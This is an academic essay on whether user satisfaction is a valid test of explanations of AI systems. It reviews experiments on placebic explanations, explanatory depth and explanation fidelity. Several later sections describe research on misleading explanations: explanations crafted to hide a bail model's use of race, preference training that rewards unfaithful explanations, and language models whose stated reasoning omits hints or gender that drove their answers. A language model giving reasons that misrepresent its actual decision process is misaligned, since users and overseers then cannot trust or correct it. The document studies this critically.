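Because the cases are invented, they can't show how often ratings and abilities diverge, so they leave open whether satisfaction is a useful measure of understanding. But they do count against the constitutive claim that satisfying users is what makes an explanation good. That claim implies that the son's explanation was excellent, even though it left him unable to make an informed decision about his father's life. The claim looks even less plausible when the explainer's interests conflict with the user's, since, as Speith and colleagues point out, the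 explainer may then have an incentive to create a false sense of understanding. An employer could reduce complaints by sending rejected applicants explanations that they found satisfying but couldn't use to detect discrimination, and these would be good explanations on the satisfaction account.

### Who sets the purpose

A satisfaction theorist has a better reply, which is that explanations are good or bad only relative to a purpose, and someone has to choose that purpose. Nyrup and Robinson say their framework is neutral about which purposes matter. If managers, philosophers or software companies choose, they may impose purposes that the users don't share. Users know their own work, so they are best placed to decide what an explanation is for.

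Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital project to detect sepsis in which the clinicians were not interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data the model used, how the developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. A developer who hadn't consulted them might have spent months trying to explain the causes.

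However, choosing a purpose is different from judging whether an explanation has achieved it. The son is entitled to decide that he wants to know what life his father could have, but his satisfaction with the picture doesn't show that he now knows. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) defines a good explanation as one that changes the listener's beliefs in a way that helps the listener achieve their own further goals. This standard depends on the listener's goals but not on their approval. Someone can therefore accept everything the satisfaction theorist says about who should choose the purpose and still reject satisfaction as the test.

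Langer and colleagues say that explanations succeed by satisfying what stakeholders want, meaning that they fulfill the want, not that they make stakeholders feel satisfied. Their view therefore differs from the satisfaction account, despite the similar wording. For example, patients' desire for a fair system is fulfilled only if the system is fair and the patients can tell whether it is. Neither condition is met when a patient is happy with an unfair system.

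Users' authority over the purpose also has limits. Langer and colleagues argue that some of the things people want from a system are not morally or legally justifiable. An applicant may ask for an explanation of a low score on a selection test, but a full answer could let later applicants cheat. Users may also overlook a purpose they would endorse if they thought of it. The physician at the new hospital might never ask about antidepressants, because she has no reason to suspect they affect the model. The people who use a system are also often not the ones it affects most. In the consciousness case, the patient cannot fill in a questionnaire, although the physician and the family can.

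These limits don't give anyone else the right to choose the purpose. Nyrup and Robinson think people have to settle disagreements about purposes by ethical argument, and they accept an awkward consequence of this. Suppose the only purpose is to help relatives tell a coherent story about a patient's illness, whether or not it is true. If the relatives believe in astrology, an explanation based on the stars' positions could be a good one. In this case their account comes close to the satisfaction account, since a story that makes sense to the relatives will probably satisfy them too.

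Nyrup and Robinson reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose. Relatives usually want a story that is also true, and giving them one that is only coherent could be paternalistic and manipulative. But Nyrup and Robinson acknowledge that when a patient is dying, someone might argue that helping people find a meaningful account of the end of a life should come before accuracy. They don't say whether that argument succeeds.

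## Whether satisfied users understand more

The son who gave top marks to an explanation he couldn't use is invented, and one real case like his would barely weaken the claim that satisfaction is a usable measure of understanding. Thermometers are usable even though they miss some infections. The claim fails only if such cases are common. Critics think they are, because a satisfaction rating records whether people feel they understand, and people often feel they understand things they don't.

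### The sense of understanding

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel separated the quality of an explanation from its effect on the person who receives it. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), he compares explanations with mathematical proofs. An argument can completely satisfy a beginner without being a proof by a mathematician's standards, so mathematics needs a concept of proof that doesn't depend on who is reading. Hempel wanted a similarly objective concept of explanation for science. On his account, a scientific explanation shows how an event follows, with certainty or some probability, from general laws and particular facts.

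One of his examples is a man who couldn't work out why his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television was directly under the thermostat, so it warmed the thermostat, which shut off the heating. This answer explains the cold only because of how thermostats work, but the man might be satisfied with it even if he had no idea how they work.

Hempel accepted that explaining something *to a person* means making it intelligible to that person, and that an explanation that works for one person may fail for another. A defender of the satisfaction account could reply that explanations of software are of this personal kind. Hempel's argument also counts equally against some critics of the account, who think explanations should be judged by the understanding they give, because, as Páez points out, Hempel treated understanding itself as a psychological by-product of explanation.

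*Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) makes a narrower objection that targets only the feeling of understanding. Trout argues that "feeling right" is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be good. The ancient physician Galen presumably had this feeling when he traced a patient's melancholy to black bile. People can also learn without it: in one line of experiments, listeners identified words more quickly in voices they had heard before, even though they hadn't noticed that they were learning the voices.

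Trout traces the feeling of understanding partly to two biases, hindsight bias and overconfidence. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was predictable all along. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were. Months later, 84% of these people remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been. Overconfidence appeared in a study of common causes of death, where people who gave 100 to 1 odds that they were right were right only 73% of the time.

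A cardiologist reading the heart-failure prototype's bar chart is open to both biases. She sees the chart together with the prediction, so a high risk score with NT-proBNP as the main reason may look like what she would have expected anyway. Trout suggests that the feeling of understanding also leads people to stop looking for other explanations. If so, a satisfying chart could keep her from asking what else might have raised the score.

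The philosopher Henk de Regt thought Trout was dismissing understanding as irrelevant to knowledge. Trout rejects this reading in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*. Trout had originally argued that the feeling is a good guide to understanding only when the explanation behind it is accurate, which the cardiologist can't check.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this suspicion experimentally in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items worked, with a causal link between each step and the next, and rated their understanding again.

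Their ratings fell. Trying to produce an explanation seemed to show people that they didn't have one. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that it was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This is a problem for questionnaires about software, because how a random forest reaches its output is a question about a mechanism.

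These participants were rating what they already knew about household objects, whereas users of explainable software have just received an explanation, which may make the problem worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) found the same illusion with explanations of individual AI predictions. People thought they understood the system, though the explanations were not enough for that, and they lowered their ratings of their understanding after a test.

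*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three studies in which people who tried to explain one thing then claimed to know less about unrelated things. After struggling to explain a zipper, for example, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. The fall in ratings in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence as well as the discovery of a particular gap. This result doesn't help the measurement claim, though, because ratings that can change after a few minutes spent on an unrelated topic are not a steady measure of what people know.

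### Explanations with no content

A direct way to test whether people respond to an explanation's content is to remove the content. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz did this in a 1978 study. An experimenter approached people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some requests came with no reason, some with a real one (the experimenter was in a rush), and some with an empty one (the experimenter had to make copies, which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier). The researchers called the empty reason "placebic". The table shows how many people agreed.

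| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was large. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz concluded that people consider the content of a reason only when something prompts them to, such as a serious inconvenience. The study measured compliance, not satisfaction or understanding, so it is only a precursor to the experiments on software.

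In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea in software, in a small study of a prototype that recommended healthy food. Shymanski and colleagues report that users trusted the recommendations more when they came with a real explanation, and that a placebic explanation increased trust in the same way. Other experiments suggest that an explanation's content sometimes matters. In one, people who saw meaningful highlighting on images differed in confidence from people who saw meaningless highlighting. In another, placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them but not when they thought a machine had.

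None of these results measures what users learned. To find that out, researchers need to ask people to rate real and placebic explanations and then test their understanding.

### A test with chess puzzles

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew the rules of chess. The puzzles used forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Participants had up to ten practice puzzles. When they made a wrong move, the software recommended the best move.

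One group received only the recommendation. A second also received a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which participants already knew because the software had just recommended the move. A third received an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then attempted five more puzzles without help.

The score for each puzzle was 1 divided by the square root of moves × seconds, so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest. Solving a two-move puzzle without error would score 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and 0.102 if it took 48.

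| Group | People in test | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The placebic group did well while the software was helping, but its performance then dropped by about a fifth. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group on the test. It also scored higher than the group without explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant.

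Participants then rated nine statements about their satisfaction with the practice section and the software, and about how much the software's explanations had helped. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these. On average, participants even rated the actionable explanations as slightly less helpful than the placebic ones.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference. The ratings and test scores also come from partly different people. Shymanski and colleagues discarded test attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes, leaving 208 of 371 attempts and 70 of 97 people, but 96 people answered the survey.

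### A test with pension decisions

The second study by Shymanski and colleagues, *Beyond Satisfaction*, fixed some of these faults. It recruited 189 participants through the research platform Prolific and divided them into three equal groups. They chose when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. People who claim later receive larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age to claim depends mainly on how long they will live. For couples, it can also depend on the difference between the spouses' benefits.

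Participants had seven and a half minutes for ten practice scenarios. After each one, everyone saw the best ages to file, taken from an online pension calculator, and how many years off their own choices were. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic group also read that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The actionable group instead read that the person would live a long time and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. Participants then did ten test scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

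| Group (63 people each) | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group again did significantly better on the test than the placebic group, by about half a year per choice. It also earned significantly larger bonuses than the group without explanations, but its errors were not significantly smaller. The benefit was modest. The type of explanation accounted for about 6% of the variation in test errors, and the group without explanations improved nearly as much between practice and test as the actionable group did.

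Shymanski and colleagues used an equivalence test this time, which can show that two averages are close, rather than only that a study failed to find a difference. They counted average ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The placebic and actionable groups had equivalent satisfaction with the software, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.048).

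The other two ratings, for satisfaction with the practice section and for how much the explanations had helped, showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Both averages favoured the actionable group, and a study with 63 people in each group could easily miss differences of that size. So the paper's summary, that users found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, holds for one measure and remains open for the other two.

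The study also correlated each person's ratings with their test errors. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher ratings always went with smaller errors, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Rating | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice section | −0.39 |
| How much the explanations helped | −0.32 |
| Satisfaction with the software | −0.07 |

In the top two figures, people who were more satisfied with the practice also chose better. This correlation appears to support the measurement claim, but it may show only that people remembered how they had done. Participants gave these ratings after the test, in which they had seen their error and bonus for every choice. One of the statements they rated was that the practice section had prepared them well for the test, and someone who has just lost their bonus is unlikely to agree with that.

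Satisfaction with the software was almost unrelated to performance. However, the satisfaction measure averages three statements, and only one mentions explanations. The other two are about enjoying the software and enjoying working with it, and a person could enjoy neither but still think the explanations were excellent.

### Data scientists and their charts

Very few people in the pension study called themselves experts on Social Security, but data scientists who build models might be expected to know when they have understood an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP charts, and others used charts from a generalised additive model, which people can read directly because it adds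 up a separate contribution from each input.

The researchers had planted problems in the data. They had, for example, changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a strange jump in income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed the jump. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote about the jump at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

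A survey of 197 data scientists followed. Each chart had an axis for a score, such as the SHAP score, that measures an input's contribution. Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score meant on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the charts at all. Many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions.

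Kaur and colleagues rearranged the names of the inputs for about half of the participants, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they did not have significantly less confidence that the explanations were reasonable, and they considered the model just as ready for use. So they noticed a problem but blamed it on the model rather than the explanations.

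### Newer results

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a placebic experiment on written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers. The explanations did not make the models more accurate on any of the five tasks, but they raised the models' stated confidence. The placebic comparison suggested that this rise came from the presence of text, regardless of what it said.

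The effect on confidence varied. In one task, the readers had to judge how far off a forecast was. When they already had the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, adding a written explanation changed their confidence very little (from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5), and their accuracy fell slightly, from 41.7% to 39.2%. Neither change was significant. The experiment tested how two language models respond to explanations, so it can't replace a repetition of Shymanski and colleagues' work with people.

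*Explanation Navigator* (2026) did test people, but it studied how to stop them from drawing conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Users who were told what a feature-importance chart did and didn't cover rated it as less detailed than users who weren't told. The effect did not appear with a second kind of chart. One of the eight statements on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale is about whether an explanation has enough detail, so telling users about an explanation's limits could lower its score even if it leaves them better informed.

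### Three replies

A defender of satisfaction as a measure can object that the chess and pension studies tested teaching. The explanations taught people how to win at chess or when to claim a pension, which people can learn without understanding the software. Shymanski and colleagues partly agree, as they think their findings apply most strongly to software that teaches.

The objection is only half right. The calculator was reliable, so its answers were the correct answers on the pension test, and a participant who learned to choose well also learned to predict the calculator. With an unreliable medical model, knowing the task would no longer mean knowing the software, since a doctor who knows more medicine might predict the model's mistakes less well. The pension study provides no evidence about ratings in that case. But participants in the studies by Kaur and colleagues and by Baer and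 colleagues were examining a model. In Baer and colleagues' study, participants' ratings matched their ability to predict a simulated AI only when its explanations were fully correct.

A second reply is that satisfaction may reflect understanding among experts. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge some evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, data scientists who were more confident that they understood the charts did better on questions about reading them. The correlation was 0.49, which is substantial and shows that self-ratings have some value.

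This relationship, however, is with people's confidence in their own understanding, not with their approval of the explanation. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately but were slightly less convinced that the explanations were reasonable. A questionnaire that measured only approval would have given lower scores to the people who understood more.

Experts are also subject to the illusion. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is, and Trout cites evidence that physicists and economists are overconfident when reasoning about their own subjects. Medical users, moreover, are not experts in random forests, since their expertise is in medicine.

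Better questionnaires might close some of the gap. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* found that people rate their understanding lower when the question makes clear that it is about mechanisms. People who ask how a Bluetooth speaker works usually want to know how to connect their phone to it, and users who agree with "I understand how the software works" may likewise mean that they know how to use it. A researcher could instead ask users whether they could list the steps by which the software turns seven blood values into a risk score.

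Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. If every cardiologist rated herself a point lower, the questionnaire would be no better at separating those who understand the software from those who don't. The pension study suggests that questionnaires could be improved, because the statements about what people had learned were more closely related to performance than the statements about enjoyment. But although the improved questionnaire would still rely on self-reports, users would be reporting what they can do rather than how satisfied they are.

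### Where the damage falls

Among the account's claims, the results most weaken the measurement claim as applied to understanding. In the pension study, a researcher who chose between the two kinds of explanation by users' satisfaction with the software would have had no reason to prefer the one that taught people something. The evidence is limited to two small benefits on teaching tasks and one narrow finding of equivalence, and the questionnaires mixed satisfaction with other things. It is still enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who uses ratings in place of a test of understanding. It doesn't show that ratings never track understanding, and it leaves open whether they track other qualities.

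Test scores cannot refute the constitutive claim that satisfying users is what makes an explanation good. But if the groups were equally satisfied, defenders of the claim must accept that the placebic explanations of pensions were as good as the actionable ones, even though people who read the placebic ones missed the best age by half a year more per choice and earned smaller bonuses.

These experiments do little to weaken the practical claim that designers should aim at satisfaction because it gets software used, since none of them followed people to see whether they kept using the software. But they raise a doubt about how designers could act on that claim. Shymanski and colleagues expected any coherent explanation to satisfy people more than none, but neither study found a significant increase in satisfaction. They suspect that the chess players found the explanations annoying, because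 the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

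## Whether satisfying explanations are true to the model

The placebic explanations in the chess and pension studies were useless but true. A post hoc explanation, by contrast, can be detailed, relevant and easy to follow but wrong about the model. This failure of fidelity is the basis for a separate objection to the satisfaction account.

Users see a model's output and an explanation, but not the computation behind the output, so they usually can't check whether the explanation describes that computation correctly. If the heart-failure model relied mainly on creatinine but a faulty method put NT-proBNP at the top of the bar chart, the cardiologist might well prefer the false chart, which matches her expectations, to a true one.

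Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which real explanation methods also produced reassuring explanations, even for untrained models. These models had learned nothing, so the explanations had no learned reasoning to describe. Explanations from language models are also difficult to check. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), even developers find it extremely hard to evaluate whether such explanations are faithful. Yet many participants in that study, especially those who knew little about language models, took ChatGPT's explanations as somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

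### Lipton and Herman on preference

In 2017 two short papers criticised the practice of judging explanations by what people will accept. Zachary Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* takes its title from the argument from adoption. Lipton thinks people are right to be uneasy about machine learning, since a program that has no concept of a loan perhaps shouldn't decide who gets one. But he denies that "the doctor won't accept it" is a sufficient foundation for a field of research. He thinks researchers need to ask what doctors won't accept, what they want instead, and whether what they want is reasonable and feasible.

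A doctor who rejects a program may doubt its accuracy, fear a lawsuit or dislike the extra work. An explanatory chart may persuade her to use the program without addressing any of these concerns, so her acceptance doesn't show that anyone has fixed the problem behind her refusal.

Herman describes how evaluation based on people's preferences could make explanations less faithful. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some fidelity to suit users' preferences, knowledge or limitations. The label "persuasive" isn't always a criticism, because Herman applies it even to shortening a decision tree so that people can follow it.

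People understand and trust a model more when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation adjusted towards them can score better than one that stays true to the model. Journals then publish the methods with the best scores and other researchers build on them, so users' biases could spread through the field without anyone intending it. Herman offers no experiment showing that this has happened.

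Herman proposes two ways for developers to keep control of the trade-off. One is to build the most faithful explanation they can and only then adapt it to users. For example, they might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut everything below the tenth level. Comparing the two trees would show how much fidelity the smaller one had lost.

The other is to include users' expectations openly in the formula that developers minimise when they fit an explanation. Herman's example adds this penalty:

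*C* × sum of (user's expected output − explanation's output)²

*C* runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the model gives a patient a risk of 0.9, the cardiologist expects 0.5, and *C* is 0.5. If the developers also measure infidelity by squared error, the best compromise is an explanation that implies a risk of about 0.77. The explanation understates the model's figure by about 0.13, but the developers know this and can reduce the error by lowering *C*. Herman concedes that developers may leave out biases that matter, and that finding out what each user believes is expensive.

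### Experiments that separate persuasion from information

In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), a paper on software that recommends books, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney had already found a way to measure the difference between persuading people and informing them. Earlier research had looked for explanations that made people accept a recommendation, a goal Bilgic and Mooney call "promotion". They wanted explanations that let people predict how much they would like the book. They call this goal "satisfaction", meaning satisfaction with the book rather than with the explanation, because someone who predicts well will end up with a book they like.

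Their 34 participants, mostly students, read an explanation without seeing the book's title or author and rated the book from 1 to 5. They then examined the book itself and rated it again. If the explanation was informative, the two ratings should agree. Explanations that showed how users with similar tastes had rated the book led people to overestimate it. Earlier research had found this style especially persuasive. People's estimates were more accurate when the explanation listed the words in the book's description that had led to the recommendation, or the user's own past ratings that had influenced it most.

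Bilgic and Mooney compared explanations with people's later opinions, not with the software's computation, so they didn't measure fidelity. But their result shows that a developer who picks the most persuasive explanation may pick one that informs people poorly.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tried to build explanations that would mislead people about a model. The model predicted which defendants would flee or commit another crime, using records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. First, the researchers asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before or had missed a court date.

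Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail history and missed court dates. They also wrote three explanations as if-then rules, and each explanation matched the model's output in at least 97% of cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

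| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail history and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the third explanation were almost ten times as likely to approve the model as students who saw its actual rules. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference is very large. The study measured trust rather than satisfaction, but the students trusted the model when the explanation contained what they wanted to see, and the same explanations would probably have scored well on a satisfaction questionnaire.

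The students mostly justified their decisions by whether race and gender appeared. This was a sensible check, but the information they were given was false. Of six further students who could question the system interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model.

The third explanation could match the model so well without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant carry some of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can leave out the input a model uses even when their outputs agree perfectly. If inputs A and B always have equal values, and the model checks whether B is at least zero, an explanation that uses A instead will produce the same output in every case, despite naming the wrong input. Many researchers, including Lakkaraju and Bastani, define fidelity as agreement between outputs.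 The proof shows that this agreement is only a proxy for an accurate description of what the model did.

### Explanations trained for approval

When developers write a few honest explanations and ask users to rate them, the more accurate ones may well get higher ratings, because users can spot some errors. Ratings become less informative about accuracy when software searches for the explanations users will rate most highly. If ratings also depend on fluency, confidence and agreement with what users already believe, a search through thousands of candidates will tend to find explanations that score well on these qualities, whether or not they are true.

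Developers of language models run a search of this kind. In a common form of training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show that this training can make a language model's explanations less faithful. The reward model scores both the answer and the explanation but receives no information about how the language model reached the answer. For example, a language model that grades essays might be influenced by the student's name. An explanation that mentioned the name would look biased and score badly, while one about the essay's structure would score well, so training would favour the false explanation.

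In controlled tests, Ferreira and colleagues made models less likely to produce misleading explanations by giving the reward model an estimate of which parts of the input actually affected the answer. So preference training doesn't have to reduce fidelity, but in these tests developers had to add information that they could not get from people's approval.

Developers can also train for fidelity directly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used a separate method to estimate which word had most influenced a model's answer, then trained the model to name such words in its explanations. The explanations became more faithful, and some of the improvement carried over to new tasks and to explanations of several words. Making explanations look more sensible is a less dependable way to improve fidelity. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*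 (2026) tested training methods meant to make image classifiers rely on the relevant part of a picture. Some made the highlighting that explains a classifier's answer more plausible to people, but improved its fidelity less consistently.

### Whether language models' stated reasons match what drove their answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers often test this reasoning by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which the model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then repeat the question with an added remark that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

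Satisfying explanations are often not true to the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in which the rate of faithful reasoning was as low as 25% for some types of hint. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that leaves out one influence may still describe the others correctly. Faithfulness also varies between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the comparison used only one type of hint.

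Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation reveals instead of looking for omissions. Their test resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, with language models in place of human participants. In one task, a model reads a patient's profile, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will judge a similar patient whose profile differs in at most two features. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

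(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the error rate falls from 25% to 18%, so the score is 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outside observer lacks.

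But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models answered wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Many readers would find the stated principle respectable, but they couldn't have learned from it that gender affected the choice.

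Mayne and colleagues' test also has the weakness that Lakkaraju and Bastani identified, because an explanation can support good predictions while naming the wrong cause. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) instead compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all such tests are proxies because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

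Researchers therefore have to choose which test to use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this choice depends partly on the purpose of the explanation and the rules that govern it. Its example is the notice that tells a customer why a bank refused them credit. This makes it difficult to treat fidelity as a simple replacement for satisfaction. But it doesn't help the satisfaction account, because customers' approval of a notice can't show which test of its truth is right.

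### Whether people prefer the accurate explanations

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people which explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Few participants could solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right.

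The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written before answering, and a third saw a summary of that reasoning. The other two saw post hoc explanations from a different model, DeepSeek-V3. One of these groups saw only arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw with the answer | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached it | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
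|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Written reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Participants gave their highest ratings to the one-sided argument, although the model that wrote it had no part in producing the answer. They gave their lowest ratings to the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 had actually written. This is strong evidence against using such ratings to measure fidelity, but it doesn't quite show that people prefer false explanations to true ones. Palod and colleagues didn't measure the fidelity of any of the explanations, and they stress that written reasoning may misrepresent what a model did. Such reasoning can also be long and hard to read.

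Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the written reasoning accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the same gap as in the two-sided group. The gap was 16 points with the one-sided argument and only 6 with no explanation. The one-sided argument made people accept slightly more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers much more.

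The helpfulness ratings weren't consistently related to how well people judged the answers. When people found the written reasoning helpful, they judged 55.8% of answers correctly, compared with 66.7% when they didn't. With the one-sided argument, they did better when they found it helpful (59.6%) than when they didn't (50.0%). A developer who saw only the ratings couldn't tell whether a high rating went with better or worse judgment.

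Other research also suggests that people don't notice differences in fidelity. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. A wrong answer is a different fault from an unfaithful explanation, since a model can faithfully describe how it reached a wrong answer.

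Palod and colleagues suspect that the one-sided arguments were persuasive because developers had trained the model to satisfy users. They didn't test this, since their experiment included no model without such training.

### Explanations as useful simplifications

Critics of post hoc explanations sometimes demand near-perfect fidelity. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the model. She concludes that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. Babic and colleagues (2021) conclude that such explanations provide only "ersatz understanding".

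Fleisher, who defines explainability in terms of understanding, sets out this objection as an argument with three premises. The first two are that post hoc explanations compute something different from the model and that their outputs don't always match the model's. The third is that an explanation with both faults probably gives little understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientific models often have the same faults.

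The ideal gas law, for example, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules had no effect on one another. They do, and a more complicated equation takes this into account. But the simple law is nearly right under many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

Fleisher applies this idea to LIME, a post hoc method that explains a single output. To explain why a model refused a loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, with a different income or debt, and records the model's decision on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those decisions and reports the inputs with the largest weights. The model may not compute anything like a weighted sum, but Fleisher thinks this misrepresentation has three benefits:

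- It makes the explanation simple enough to understand.
- By setting some weights to zero, it marks inputs that made no important difference.
- It directs attention to patterns that matter to the user, such as the effect of a small rise in income, and leaves out others.

These benefits don't justify every false explanation since, as Fleisher points out, anyone can make up a simple model that is obviously false. We need the same kinds of reasons to trust a post hoc explanation as to trust a scientific model, for instance that it fits the data and makes good predictions. Fleisher admits that many current uses may not meet this standard, partly because LIME and SHAP often identify different inputs as most important to the same output.

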